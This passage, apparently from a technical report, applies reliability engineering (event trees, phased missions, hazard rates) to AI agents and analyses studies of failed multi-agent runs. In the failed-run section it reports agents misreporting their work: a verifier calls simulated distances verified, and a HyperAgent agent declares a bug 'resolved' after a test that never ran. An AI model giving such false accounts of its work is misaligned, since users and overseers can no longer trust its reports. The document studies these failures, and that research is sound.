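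These models can include many features that are awkward to represent in ordinary Markov chains. Chraibi and colleagues mention ageing parts, failures on demand and delays before a repair. For an ageing part, the modeller adds the part's age to the position and lets the hazard rate depend on that age, which preserves the Markov condition.

### Building the tree by hand

A dynamic event tree explores such a process by following the possible sequences one at a time. A simulator runs the system forward and splits the run whenever a branching rule is met. For the tank, the initiating event is the valve sticking shut, and the program goes through these steps:

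1. Run the simulator from the present state until a branching rule applies.
2. Save the complete state, including the mode, level, temperature and time.
3. Start one branch for each possible outcome, and multiply the probability of the run so far by the probability of that outcome.
4. Drop any branch whose probability is below a cutoff, and add its probability to a running total.
5. Continue each remaining branch from the saved state until it reaches a top event or the end of the period.
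6. Add up the probabilities of the branches for each outcome, and report the dropped total with them.

The valve sticks shut while the first pump is running, so the level rises by 1.5 metres an hour and reaches 8 metres after 40 minutes. The first rule applies at that level, and the run splits into a branch where the controller acts (probability 0.8) and one where it fails (probability 0.2). If the controller fails, the first pump keeps running and the tank overflows 80 minutes later.

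If the controller acts, both pumps stop, the level stays at 8 metres and the tank begins to heat. Either pump may now stick on. If one does, the tank overflows 80 minutes later, because the valve is shut and nothing can drain the water. A pump could stick on at any moment, but a tree can have only a limited number of branches. A second rule therefore splits the run every six hours, with a side branch for the case where a pump has stuck on since the last split. The survival formula gives that branch's probability from the temperatures the simulator has just calculated.

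In the heating phase, a pump that sticks off needs no separate branch because it changes neither the level nor the temperature. It still affects the probabilities, since a pump stuck off can no longer stick on. The tree also drops the cases where a pump fails in the first 40 minutes, or in the 80 minutes after the controller has failed, because each has a probability below the cutoff of 0.01.

| Branch | Probability | Outcome | Hours after the valve sticks |
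|---|---|---|---|
| Controller fails | 0.194 | Overflow | 2 |
| Controller acts, a pump sticks on within 6 hours | 0.060 | Overflow | 2 to 8 |
| A pump sticks on after 6 to 12 hours | 0.135 | Overflow | 8 to 14 |
| A pump sticks on after 12 to 18 hours | 0.213 | Overflow | 14 to 20 |
| A pump sticks on after more than 18 hours | 0.144 | Overflow | 20 to 25 |
| No pump sticks on | 0.239 | Overheating | 24 |
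| Dropped branches | 0.014 | Not followed | – |

The probabilities of the overflow branches add up to 0.747 before rounding. The dropped branches might all end in overflow, or none of them might, so the true probability of overflow lies between 0.747 and 0.761. Storm's partial Markov chains give bounds for the same reason, with the frontier states in place of the dropped branches.

One of de Saporta and Zhang's runs follows the fourth row of the table. The valve sticks shut at 1.71 hours, the level reaches 8 metres at 2.37 hours, and the controller acts. The second pump sticks on at 18.22 hours, almost 16 hours into the heating. By then the liquid is at about 78°C, and parts fail 23 times as fast as at 20°C.

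Without the loop, if the pumps kept the failure rates they have at 30.9°C, the probability of overflow would be about 0.33 instead of 0.75, and overheating would look like the main danger. Chraibi and colleagues describe the static approximations in event trees as conservative, meaning that they overestimate risk. On the tank, however, constant failure rates underestimate the risk of overflow.

The six-hour rule does not affect the totals in the table, because a pump that sticks on leads to overflow no matter when it sticks, but it does limit what the tree can show about timing. If a repair crew could reach the tank 17 hours after the valve sticks, the tree would not show how many overflows the crew would prevent, because the fourth row covers all those between 14 and 20 hours. The analyst would have to add splits around 17 hours to find out.

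Programs and methods of this kind include DYLAM (Dynamic Logical Analytical Methodology), DETAM (Dynamic Event Tree Analysis Method) and ADS (originally the Accident Dynamic Simulator). Cojazzi used DYLAM on the tank in 1996. Pérez Castañeda includes all three in the thesis *Évaluation par simulation de la sûreté de fonctionnement de systèmes* (2009) and treats the tank as the field's standard test.

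### The same tank with random runs

Monte Carlo simulation uses the same simulator but draws each outcome at random instead of following all of them. In each run, Zhang and colleagues repeat four steps: they draw a failure time for every part that can still fail, calculate when the level or temperature will next reach a threshold, move the process forward to whichever event comes first, and draw the new mode.

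For the sequence with the stuck valve, the tree needs far less simulated time than random sampling. It follows the first 40 minutes once and the heating once, with an 80-minute side branch at each split, for a total of about 30 simulated hours. A random run lasts about 15 hours on average, so a thousand runs take 15,000 simulated hours, most of which repeat the same early hours. The overflow probability estimated from those runs would have a typical error of 0.014, about the same as the probability dropped by the tree.

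The advantage disappears over longer periods with more possible failures. Suppose a tree covers the whole 1,000 hours and checks for failures every ten hours. Each of the three parts can stick in either direction during any of the 100 intervals, or not stick at all, which gives 201³ or about 8 million possible sequences even without the controller. Checking every hour would give about 8 billion. The accuracy of random sampling does not depend on the number of possible sequences. Zhang and colleagues ran a million random histories of the full problem in 17 minutes and estimated the probability of a dry-out to within 0.13 per cent.

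Dropping branches below a probability cutoff keeps such a tree small, but together those branches can hold most of the total probability. With ten-hour intervals and the failure rates at 20°C, a typical sequence in which all three parts stick has a probability of around one in ten million. If every run continued to 1,000 hours, a cutoff of one in a million would discard more than half of the total probability, even though each dropped branch looks negligible. A published tree is therefore hard to trust unless it also reports the total probability dropped.

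Random runs estimate the probability of rare failures poorly here, as they do for fault trees. Chraibi and colleagues simulated a room with three heaters that fails with probability 0.000013. A million ordinary runs gave an estimate about three times too low, while importance sampling came close with a thousand. *Adaptive importance sampling based on fault tree analysis* (2022) uses a static fault tree to guide the sampling for a pool of spent nuclear fuel. The tree only has to identify the dangerous combinations of failures, and the simulator handles the timing.

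Simulator speed matters for both methods. Zhang and colleagues could use exact formulas for the level and temperature between jumps, and simulated 100,000 histories in 97 seconds. Most industrial systems have no such formulas. In *Dynamic Reliability by Using Simulink and Stateflow*, Zhang, de Saporta and colleagues (2013) instead simulated the tank in steps of 0.01 hours, and the same number of histories took about 23 hours on a laptop. They also modelled the water supply to a nuclear steam generator, with seven components and four continuous quantities. One 18-month history took 10 to 20 seconds, so 100,000 would take about 12 to 23 days.

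### Moving probability between cells

Cell-to-cell mapping (Aldemir, 2022, *Dynamic System Analysis Using the Markov/Cell-To-Cell Mapping Technique*) divides the range of possible positions into cells and moves time forward in steps, without branches or random runs. Each combination of a cell and a mode is one state of a Markov chain. The probability of moving from one cell to another is the share of points in the first cell that the flow carries into the second during one step. The failure rates in the first cell give the probability that the mode also changes during that step.

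Dividing the tank's level into half-metre cells and its temperature into 5°C cells gives 12 × 17 cells. With 74 reachable modes, the chain has about 15,000 states, however long the run lasts. The chain merges two histories that reach the same cell and mode, whereas a tree would keep following both. Merging helps most when the level moves back and forth between 6 and 8 metres, because a tree has to split at every trip.

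In exchange, the method does not track where the level is within each cell. Suppose the valve sticks shut when the level is exactly 7 metres. The level then rises by a quarter of a metre in each ten-minute step, so half the points in a half-metre cell move to the next cell and half stay.

| Time after the valve sticks | True level | Probability that the chain has reached 8 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 7.5 metres | 0.25 |
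| 30 minutes | 7.75 metres | 0.50 |
| 40 minutes | 8 metres | 0.69 |

The true level reaches 8 metres after exactly 40 minutes. In the chain, some of the probability reaches 8 metres 20 minutes early, and 31 per cent of it has not reached it by 40 minutes. With a step of 20 minutes, every point would move exactly one cell and this error would disappear. But the temperature's rate of change depends on both the level and the temperature itself, so no single step would remove the error for both quantities.

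Tombuyses and Aldemir (1997), in *Computational-Efficiency of the Continuous Cell-to-Cell Mapping Technique*, studied a continuous-time version that keeps the cells but has no time steps. Zhang and colleagues plotted their results for the tank next to earlier results from this version. They attributed the speed of their simulation to not dividing up time or space.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of continuous quantities. If each of the steam generator's four quantities were divided into ten intervals, there would be 10,000 cells. Its components can be in about 9 × 10¹¹ combinations of states, so the chain could have up to 9 × 10¹⁵ states. Cell-to-cell mapping therefore suits systems with two or three important quantities and long, repetitive runs. A dynamic event tree is better for a short accident with few branching points, particularly if engineers want to read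 the sequences. Random runs are usually the safest of the three methods for estimating a total probability over a long period, as long as the failure is not too rare.

### Replacing parts before the tank fails

De Saporta and Zhang built their model to decide when technicians should replace all the failed parts. Replacing them too early wastes working time, but waiting too long risks losing the tank. Their program calculates a date at the start and recalculates it after every failure or controller action, because each one changes what is likely to happen next.

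In the run with the stuck valve, the program chose 18.8 hours, about 35 minutes after the second pump stuck on and 45 minutes before the tank would have overflowed. Across 100,000 simulated runs, the rule cut the share that ended in overflow, dry-out or overheating from 80.33 per cent to 0.02 per cent.

The rule works this well partly because it assumes perfect information. At each jump it receives the tank's exact level and temperature and the exact condition of every part, and the technicians replace the parts at the chosen moment. If they noticed the stuck pump an hour late, the tank would already be 20 minutes from overflowing. De Saporta and Zhang list imperfect observation as a problem for later work.

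### What an agent has in place of a temperature

An agent's working memory can play the same role as the tank's temperature. A mistake leaves wrong text in the memory, which makes further mistakes more likely, and these add more wrong text.

The tank is much easier to model than an agent because its mode, level and temperature contain everything about the past that affects the future. Two tanks at 8 metres and 50°C with the same parts stuck are equally likely to fail later, however they reached that state. No equation like the tank's describes an agent's memory. A modeller could instead track a few measurable quantities, such as the memory's length or the number of unchecked claims in it, and let the error rate depend on them.

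Researchers could test whether those quantities are enough by comparing runs that match on all of them but have different histories. A consistent difference in how often the runs later fail would mean that the model omits something important, as a tank model does without the temperature.

Cell-to-cell mapping depends on passing this test because it treats all the states in a cell as alike. A dynamic event tree depends on it less, because the modeller can save the agent's entire memory at a split and let the agent continue from there, instead of summarising the memory in a few numbers. The tree still needs a probability for each branch, and no survival formula supplies one for an agent.

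## Errors carried between phases in failed multi-agent runs

A wrong belief can stay in an agent's memory for many steps before anything depends on it. An error like this, which is present but has not yet had a visible effect, is called a latent error. Spacecraft have the same problem, since a part that breaks during launch may not matter until the vehicle is in orbit. Engineers handle it with phased-mission analysis, which covers tasks whose stages need different parts of the system to work and whose faults carry over from one stage to the next.

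### A part lost before anyone needs it

Esary and Ziehms (1975), in *Reliability analysis of phased missions*, give the example of a fire at a small chemical factory. The fire crew has to evacuate the building, contain the fire, and then bring it under control. A broken hydrant doesn't affect the evacuation, but it matters in the next phase, when the crew needs water from the hydrant or from a tanker.

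Their simplest mission has two independent parts and two phases. Phase 1 needs at least one working part, phase 2 needs both, and nobody repairs anything. Suppose each part survives each phase with probability 0.9. The mission succeeds only if both parts last through both phases, which has probability 0.9⁴ = 0.66. Multiplying separate success probabilities for the two phases gives a higher figure. Phase 1 succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 and phase 2 with probability 0.9² = 0.81, so the product is 0.80. This is too high because the 0.81 assumes that both parts are working when phase 2 starts.

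The difference comes from the 18 per cent of missions in which exactly one part fails during phase 1. The other part is enough for that phase, so nobody notices the failure, and phase 2 is certain to fail. Multiplying the phases' success probabilities treats the failed part as working again, which adds 0.18 × 0.81 = 0.146 to the true result.

The method in *Systems reliability for phased missions* calculates the probability that a mission fails in a given phase by combining success in the earlier phases with failure in the current one. For the two-part mission, the probability of failing in phase 1 is 0.01, and the probability of passing phase 1 and failing in phase 2 is 0.334. Parts already lost in phase 1 account for 0.18 of that 0.334, so more than half of the failures that appear in phase 2 began in phase 1. An investigator who examined only phase 2 would attribute them to the wrong phase.

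Another shortcut uses each part's probability of lasting from the start of the mission, which is 0.81 by the end of phase 2. This gives 0.99 × 0.81² = 0.65, which is slightly too low. If both parts last through phase 2, phase 1 must have succeeded, so the factor of 0.99 counts the same risk twice. Esary and Ziehms proved that the true value lies between the two shortcuts' results, or equals one of them, as long as the parts are independent and stay failed.

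Their exact method replaces each part with a chain of imaginary parts, one for each phase so far. In phase 2, the first part becomes A₁ and A₂, which stand for surviving phase 1 and then surviving phase 2, and the second part becomes B₁ and B₂. The mission succeeds if:

(A₁ or B₁) and (A₁ and A₂ and B₁ and B₂)

The second bracket already includes the first, so all four hypothetical parts have to work, which again gives 0.9⁴. Any phased mission of this kind reduces to an ordinary static tree, with at most one basic event per part per phase and no order-dependent gates. Analysts can solve the larger trees with binary decision diagrams, which are now widely used for phased missions, according to *Reliability analysis of general phased mission systems with a new survival signature* (2018).

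The order of the phases matters. If the phase that needs both parts comes first, the mission succeeds with probability 0.81 × 0.99 ≈ 0.80. Multiplying is exact here because the mission cannot pass the first phase with a part missing. Latent errors do more harm when the most demanding phase comes last, as it often does for an agent that works for an hour and then delivers an answer.

An inspection between the phases helps for the same reason. If it finds and replaces a lost part with probability d, then:

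P(mission succeeds) = 0.81 × (0.81 + 0.18d)

This is 0.66 without an inspection, 0.73 if the inspection finds half of the lost parts, and 0.80 if it finds them all. The first shortcut therefore gives the correct answer for a mission with a perfect inspection before phase 2.

### How Claude annotated 95 failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied how errors spread through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents share a task and pass results to each other. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

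Of these runs, 88 come from Who&When, a collection of failed runs that Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). In 29 of them, the Magentic-One system uses an orchestrator agent to direct other agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In the other 59, the CaptainAgent system's manager agent puts together a team of named experts. The Magentic-One runs have a median of 33 steps, compared with 9 for the CaptainAgent runs. The remaining seven runs come from a second collection, MAD, and are too few to analyse separately.

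A separate instance of Anthropic's Claude read each run from beginning to end and filled in 38 annotation fields under a written protocol, citing a specific step or line for every event. Wang and colleagues did not measure how well these records agree with a human annotator's, and they expect a human check would change some of them.

There is good reason for that check. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, asked six leading models to find the first mistake in runs that people had already labelled. The highest success rates were 27 per cent on software-engineering runs and 32 per cent on computer-use runs.

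Wang and colleagues have an indirect check, because Who&When includes human labels for the decisive step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude, which did not use these labels, placed the start of the error at the decisive step in 40 of the 88 runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. Earlier placements are expected because Claude was looking for the error's origin, and the decisive step often acted on a wrong assumption already in the plan.

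The two were within one step of each other in 66 per cent of the short runs and 45 per cent of the long ones. A random guess would come that close about a third of the time in a nine-step run and 9 per cent of the time in a 33-step run. The annotations are clearly better than guesswork, but the exact percentages below are less reliable than the general pattern.

### Evidence that the agents left unused

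In the Who&When runs, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the failure was 67% of the run. This gap overstates how long the errors stayed hidden, because Wang and colleagues place the failure at the step where the system outputs the wrong answer or the run ends, even if signs of trouble appeared earlier.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay between the decisive error and its first visible sign in 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. An AI model drafted the labels, and two people checked and settled them. The runs had a median length of 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign at around step 16. This is stronger evidence that errors enter early and stay latent for a while, and it comes from newer models than most of the runs in Who&When.

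Many of the errors that Wang and colleagues studied were latent only because no agent used the available evidence.

| What happened before the failure | Runs out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Something in the run contradicted the error | 68 |
| An agent received this evidence, but no agent mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on | 19 |
| An agent acted on the evidence | 7 |
| An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation | 29 |
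| The agents responded, usually with a new plan or a retry | 34 |
| The response removed part of the wrong state | 4 |
| The response removed all of the wrong state | 0 |

The contradicting evidence was present in 72 per cent of the runs, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. In one run, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

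A deviation was flagged in 31 per cent of the runs. Magentic-One's orchestrator often detected that its agents were stuck in a loop and made a new plan. The new plan changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form. Retrying a failed command has the same weakness if the agent still assumes that a folder contains only duplicates.

The zero in the last row follows almost entirely from the design of the study. The annotator had to choose a fault whose consequences reached the final failure, which ruled out any fault that the agents fully corrected in time. Suppose an inspection in the two-part mission replaced nine out of ten lost parts. A study of failed missions under the same rule would still find no successful replacements, because every failure it covered would trace back to a part that nobody replaced.

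Agents in these runs sometimes corrected their errors. In most of the 11 runs where Claude's starting point came after the human label, the labelled step was a real error that the agents later repaired, and a different error caused the failure.

The figure of 72 per cent also needs a comparison with successful runs, which Wang and colleagues did not study. Zhao and colleagues provide one for coding agents. They found visible error signals in 74 per cent of successful runs and 72 per cent of failed ones. Where signals appeared, the agents responded to at least one in 92 per cent of the successful runs, but did so before recovery became impossible in only 37 per cent of the failed ones. In terms of the two-part mission, evidence of a lost part is usually available at the inspection, and success depends much more on whether anyone acts on it.

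Part of that difference may come from the tasks, since an error message on an easy task is probably easier to act on. The comparison shows only an association, so it would take an experiment to find out how many failed runs a better response would have saved.

### What restoring the agent would have fixed

Software engineers often save a program's state at intervals so that they can return to an earlier copy after a fault. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to the moment just before the error entered would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs.

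In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would do the same thing again. In the remaining four, the error had spread to information that several agents shared, so restoring one agent would not correct it.

These are judgements about what would have happened, and Wang and colleagues did not rerun any agents. A language model's output usually varies between attempts, so some of the 56 agents might have made a better plan the second time. But the test environments made restoring look easier than it would be in real use, because in 92 of the runs no action changed a system that other people or programs shared, which left hardly anything outside the agents to undo.

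Restoring a saved state also requires someone or something to notice the error. For each error, Wang and colleagues list the controls that could have both detected and reached it. A saved state by itself qualifies in only one run. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored qualifies in 74 per cent of the runs, a fixed statement of the task agreed at the start in 67 per cent, and checking beliefs against the environment before acting on them in 43 per cent. In the two-part mission, the independent judge would be the inspector between phases. The 74 per cent counts the runs where a judge could have seen the error, and a real judge would miss some of those errors, so it is not an estimate of d.

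In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the full Who&When collection, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator and ended the run, a failure that had little to do with the agents' beliefs. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Wang and colleagues found this with a simple text search, so the finding does not depend on Claude's annotations. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs.

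### A question sent to the wrong colleague

The running example in Wang and colleagues' paper comes from a simulated software company and is not one of the 95 runs. An agent using Amazon's Nova Pro model had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the address of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Alex in the staff directory. It later sent a message beginning "Hi Alex" to a different colleague, Mike Chen. It then reported 81 times that it was waiting for Alex to reply, until the run ended after 22 minutes.

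The task suggests five phases.

| Phase | What has to be in place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Find Alex Turner | Access to the company chat | The agent renamed its own account |
| Ask for the address | Access to the company chat | The agent wrote to Mike Chen |
| Wait for the reply | A question that reached Alex | No reply came |
| Copy the repository | The address | The agent never got this far |
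| Start the server | A copy of the repository | The agent never got this far |

The second phase appeared to succeed because the chat program delivers a message to whichever colleague the agent selects, and the wrong recipient did not matter until the third phase. In a fault tree built by Esary and Ziehms's method, "question goes to the wrong person" is a basic event of the second phase and an input to the failure of the third, like a component that fails early in the two-part mission.

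The drawing also shows where a check would have been easy. The conversation's heading displayed Mike Chen's name, so comparing it with the intended recipient would have revealed the error at once. Wang and colleagues suggest such a check, along with a rule against changing the staff directory and a limit on identical waiting turns. Restoring the agent's memory would not have been enough, because the account would have kept its new name.

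A run that Zhao and colleagues describe fits the method even better. A coding agent had to enter a repository, build a website there and commit the files. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message. The agent could write web pages in any folder, so it built the whole site in the wrong one. The error surfaced at step 23, when the commit command reported that the folder was not a repository. The task fixes the order of these phases, and after step 2 a program could check the one condition that carries over, which is whether the agent is in the right folder.

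Some of the 95 runs have a similarly fixed structure. In ten CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its team a garbled or substituted task description. The team could work and even verify its results without difficulty because it was checking them against the wrong task. The correct description is lost in the first phase, but the loss matters only when the answer reaches the user.

### Phases that nobody drew in advance

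The fit is much worse where the agent decides what to do next, because Esary and Ziehms assume a fixed list of phases with fixed end times. The agent in the simulated company attempted a later phase before an earlier one when it guessed addresses for the repository and the company wiki and ran two web searches before writing to Mike Chen. Wang and colleagues label each step with one of eight phases, such as planning, acting and checking, but stress that these labels describe roles and not an order.

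Returning to a phase is the easier part of the problem, because a modeller can count each visit as a new phase if the number of visits is known in advance. Markov versions of phased-mission analysis also allow phases of random length and let the system's state determine which phase comes next. But the modeller still has to list the phases that could occur, and nobody would have listed "rename your own account". The agent's choices also change what later phases need. If one of its web searches had found the repository's address, it would not have needed a reply from Alex.

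An agent can fail even when every component works. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which a system called HyperAgent tried to fix a graphics fault in the plotting library Matplotlib. One agent ran a test that opened an interactive window, but no one operated it, so the test produced no relevant result. The agent still reported that the issue "has been resolved", and added at the end that the output was "just an example". The planning agent accepted the report, stated that the solution had passed its test, and ended the task.

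The script ran, the report arrived intact, and no program crashed. The error was in the meaning of the report, which a list of working and failed components doesn't capture. A modeller could add a basic event such as "the planner relies on a test that never took place". This covers only errors that someone anticipates, and an agent can form any number of false beliefs.

Wang and colleagues group the errors into a manageable list, attributing 42 per cent to wrong decisions, 26 per cent to invented facts or results and 11 per cent to misread or dropped observations. To model a phased mission, the analyst also needs to know which later phases depend on each error, and a category such as "invented fact" is not enough to determine that. For example, an invented test result matters when the planner decides whether to stop, while an invented address matters as soon as an agent tries to use it.

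Esary and Ziehms assume that parts fail independently and never recover, which does not suit agents either. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues give a three-state model that allows for recovery but has no phases.

No phased-mission analysis of AI agents seems to have been published by December 2026. Engineers have applied the method to drones, updating the probability of mission failure during flight. The closest work on language-model agents uses other methods. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) derives a system's failure logic from its design and calculates a range for its reliability with a Bayesian network. It also accounts for failure of the rule that combines the agents' outputs, but it does not divide the task into phases. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends breaking a workflow into steps to find where one agent's failure could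 spread to others, which would also be the natural first step in a phased-mission analysis.

Such an analysis would need data from successful runs as well as failed ones. For each phase, researchers would need to know how often an error enters, how often a check at the end of the phase finds it, and which later phases it affects. Wang and colleagues' protocol already records most of this for failed runs. As a practical first test of whether the method predicts how often agents fail, researchers could apply the protocol to every run of a system with a fixed workflow, such as a team that always plans, writes, tests and delivers.

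## Compounding errors and recovery in long agent tasks

The simplest model of a long agent run has no phases. It treats the run as a row of n steps that all have to succeed, each with the same probability p and independently of the others:

P(run succeeds) = pⁿ

If every step of a task must succeed, and each succeeds independently with a probability of 99 per cent, the probability of completing the task falls below one half at 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent per step, it falls below one half at 693 steps. In a fault tree, this model is a single OR gate over n basic events, one for each step's failure, so compounding alone doesn't require dynamic gates. Dynamic gates become useful only if an early error changes later failure rates, or if agents recover from errors.

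### A half-life for agents

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50% horizon is how long people take on tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. Agents usually finish much faster than people do.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human time. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, then:

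P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks should complete 64% of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

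A constant failure rate would arise if a task consisted of many subtasks and failing any one of them ruined the whole. It would also suggest that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes. People completed about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours and more than 20 per cent of those that take 12 hours, which seemed well above what a constant rate predicts. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the average may mix people of different ability.

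Those measurements are now out of date. In March 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. By May, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. In November, it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

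METR has little data on long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time of the time horizons changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

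### A hazard rate that seems to fall

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted another researcher's fit of METR's data to a Weibull distribution, which has one more parameter:

P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls over time if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

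The difference matters most where an agent has to be very reliable. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the two formulas give these task lengths:

| Success rate | Constant hazard rate | Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 90 per cent | 6.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 80 per cent | 12.9 hours | 6.0 hours |
| 50 per cent | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 10 per cent | 133 hours | 296 hours |

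METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, which fits slightly better than the Weibull. The log-logistic's 99% horizon is about 20 times as long as the Weibull's, and Ord concluded that nobody knows which is right. A risk analysis usually needs the top row of the table, which the data constrain least.

METR's standard fit for Opus 4.6 gives an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. Part of the gap between this ratio and Ord's original 0.32 comes from errors in the human times, which METR thinks are often wrong by a factor of two or more. These errors flatten the fitted curve, which makes the 50% horizon too long and the 80% horizon too short. METR tried a rough correction with several curves and got ratios between 0.17 and 0.20. The correction is very uncertain, but it suggests that the apparent fall in the hazard rate is partly real and partly an artefact of these errors.

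Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. The formulas above do not account for this. With a constant hazard rate, a tenfold increase in length would reduce a success rate of 95 per cent to 60 per cent. Human minutes are therefore a poor stand-in for agent steps, at least in that range.

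### Easy and hard tasks in one average

A falling hazard rate in METR's data does not necessarily mean that an agent that survives the first hour of a task is safer in the second. METR's curves compare short tasks with different, longer ones, rather than earlier and later minutes of the same task. As Ord pointed out in a footnote to his 2025 paper, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling rate even if the rate is constant within every task.

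Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour.

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Average in the row above, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.72 | – |
| 2 hours | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 4 hours | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 8 hours | 0.57 | 0.004 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

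The squaring rule holds in both task columns but not in the average. The hazard rate calculated from the average falls from 0.38 per hour at the start to 0.10 after five hours because hardly any successes on hard tasks are left at that length, so the average reflects the easy ones. Someone who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

METR's data contain such a mixture. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would all have succeeded on only 1.6% of tasks.

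This makes success rates weaker evidence of whether agents recover from errors. Agents may not be correcting themselves even if the hazard rate falls, and they may be doing so even if the success curve looks exponential.

### Whether mistakes lead to more mistakes

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argued that agents fail long tasks more often than they would if their errors were independent. They ran ten open models three times on each of 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8 per cent of the tasks that take a person up to five minutes. If a task of 30 to 120 minutes amounts to four short ones and errors are independent, the model should complete 0.758⁴, or 33.0 per cent, of these longer tasks. It completed 22.2 per cent, plus or minus 7.6 points. Khanal and colleagues attribute the shortfall to correlated errors, because an agent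 that forms a wrong hypothesis tends to keep it.

The paper's results for the other models do not support a general rule. Under the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than independence predicts, although some of those differences are within the margin of error. Mistral 24B completed 62.6 per cent of long tasks, where independence predicts 29.5, and DeepSeek V3 completed 84.8 per cent, where it predicts 74.5.

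The exponent of four is also an assumption. The long tasks take a person at least six times as long as the short ones, but tasks that take a person the same time can need different numbers of tool calls. Document tasks that take 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 calls, while software tasks of that length need 15 to 25. The average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

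Khanal and colleagues also point to runs that end before the agent completes the first subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of these runs rose from 1 per cent on short tasks to 25 per cent on very long ones. They take this increase as a sign of correlated errors, but it fits at least as well with long tasks being harder from the start, since a run that fails at its first subtask has had little time to accumulate mistakes.

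They advise splitting long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent for each. They estimate that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8 per cent on very long tasks to its short-task rate of 92.9 per cent. But 92.9 per cent is the rate for a single piece. If a task has four pieces and all must succeed, the success rate is 0.929⁴, or 74 per cent, which is worse than leaving the task whole. Splitting helps if something checks each piece and allows a second attempt. With a perfect check and independent attempts, each piece would succeed 99.5 per cent of the time and the whole task 98 per cent.

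In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a better design for isolating the effect of task length. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks, and collected more than 3,100 runs from GPT-5 and Claude models. As the tasks grew, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, came to dominate. If each type of error had its own constant rate per step, the mix would have stayed the same at every length. An AI model labelled the causes of failure, but its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 40 runs.

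A still more direct test keeps the task fixed and changes only the history. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues had language models do a simple calculation over many turns and inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Larger models also showed this effect, but models that reason before answering mostly did not. This is good evidence that an error can raise the rate of later errors, and that the effect depends on the model. A model can easily recompute a wrong sum, but an agent with a mistaken belief about a folder may have no reason to check it.

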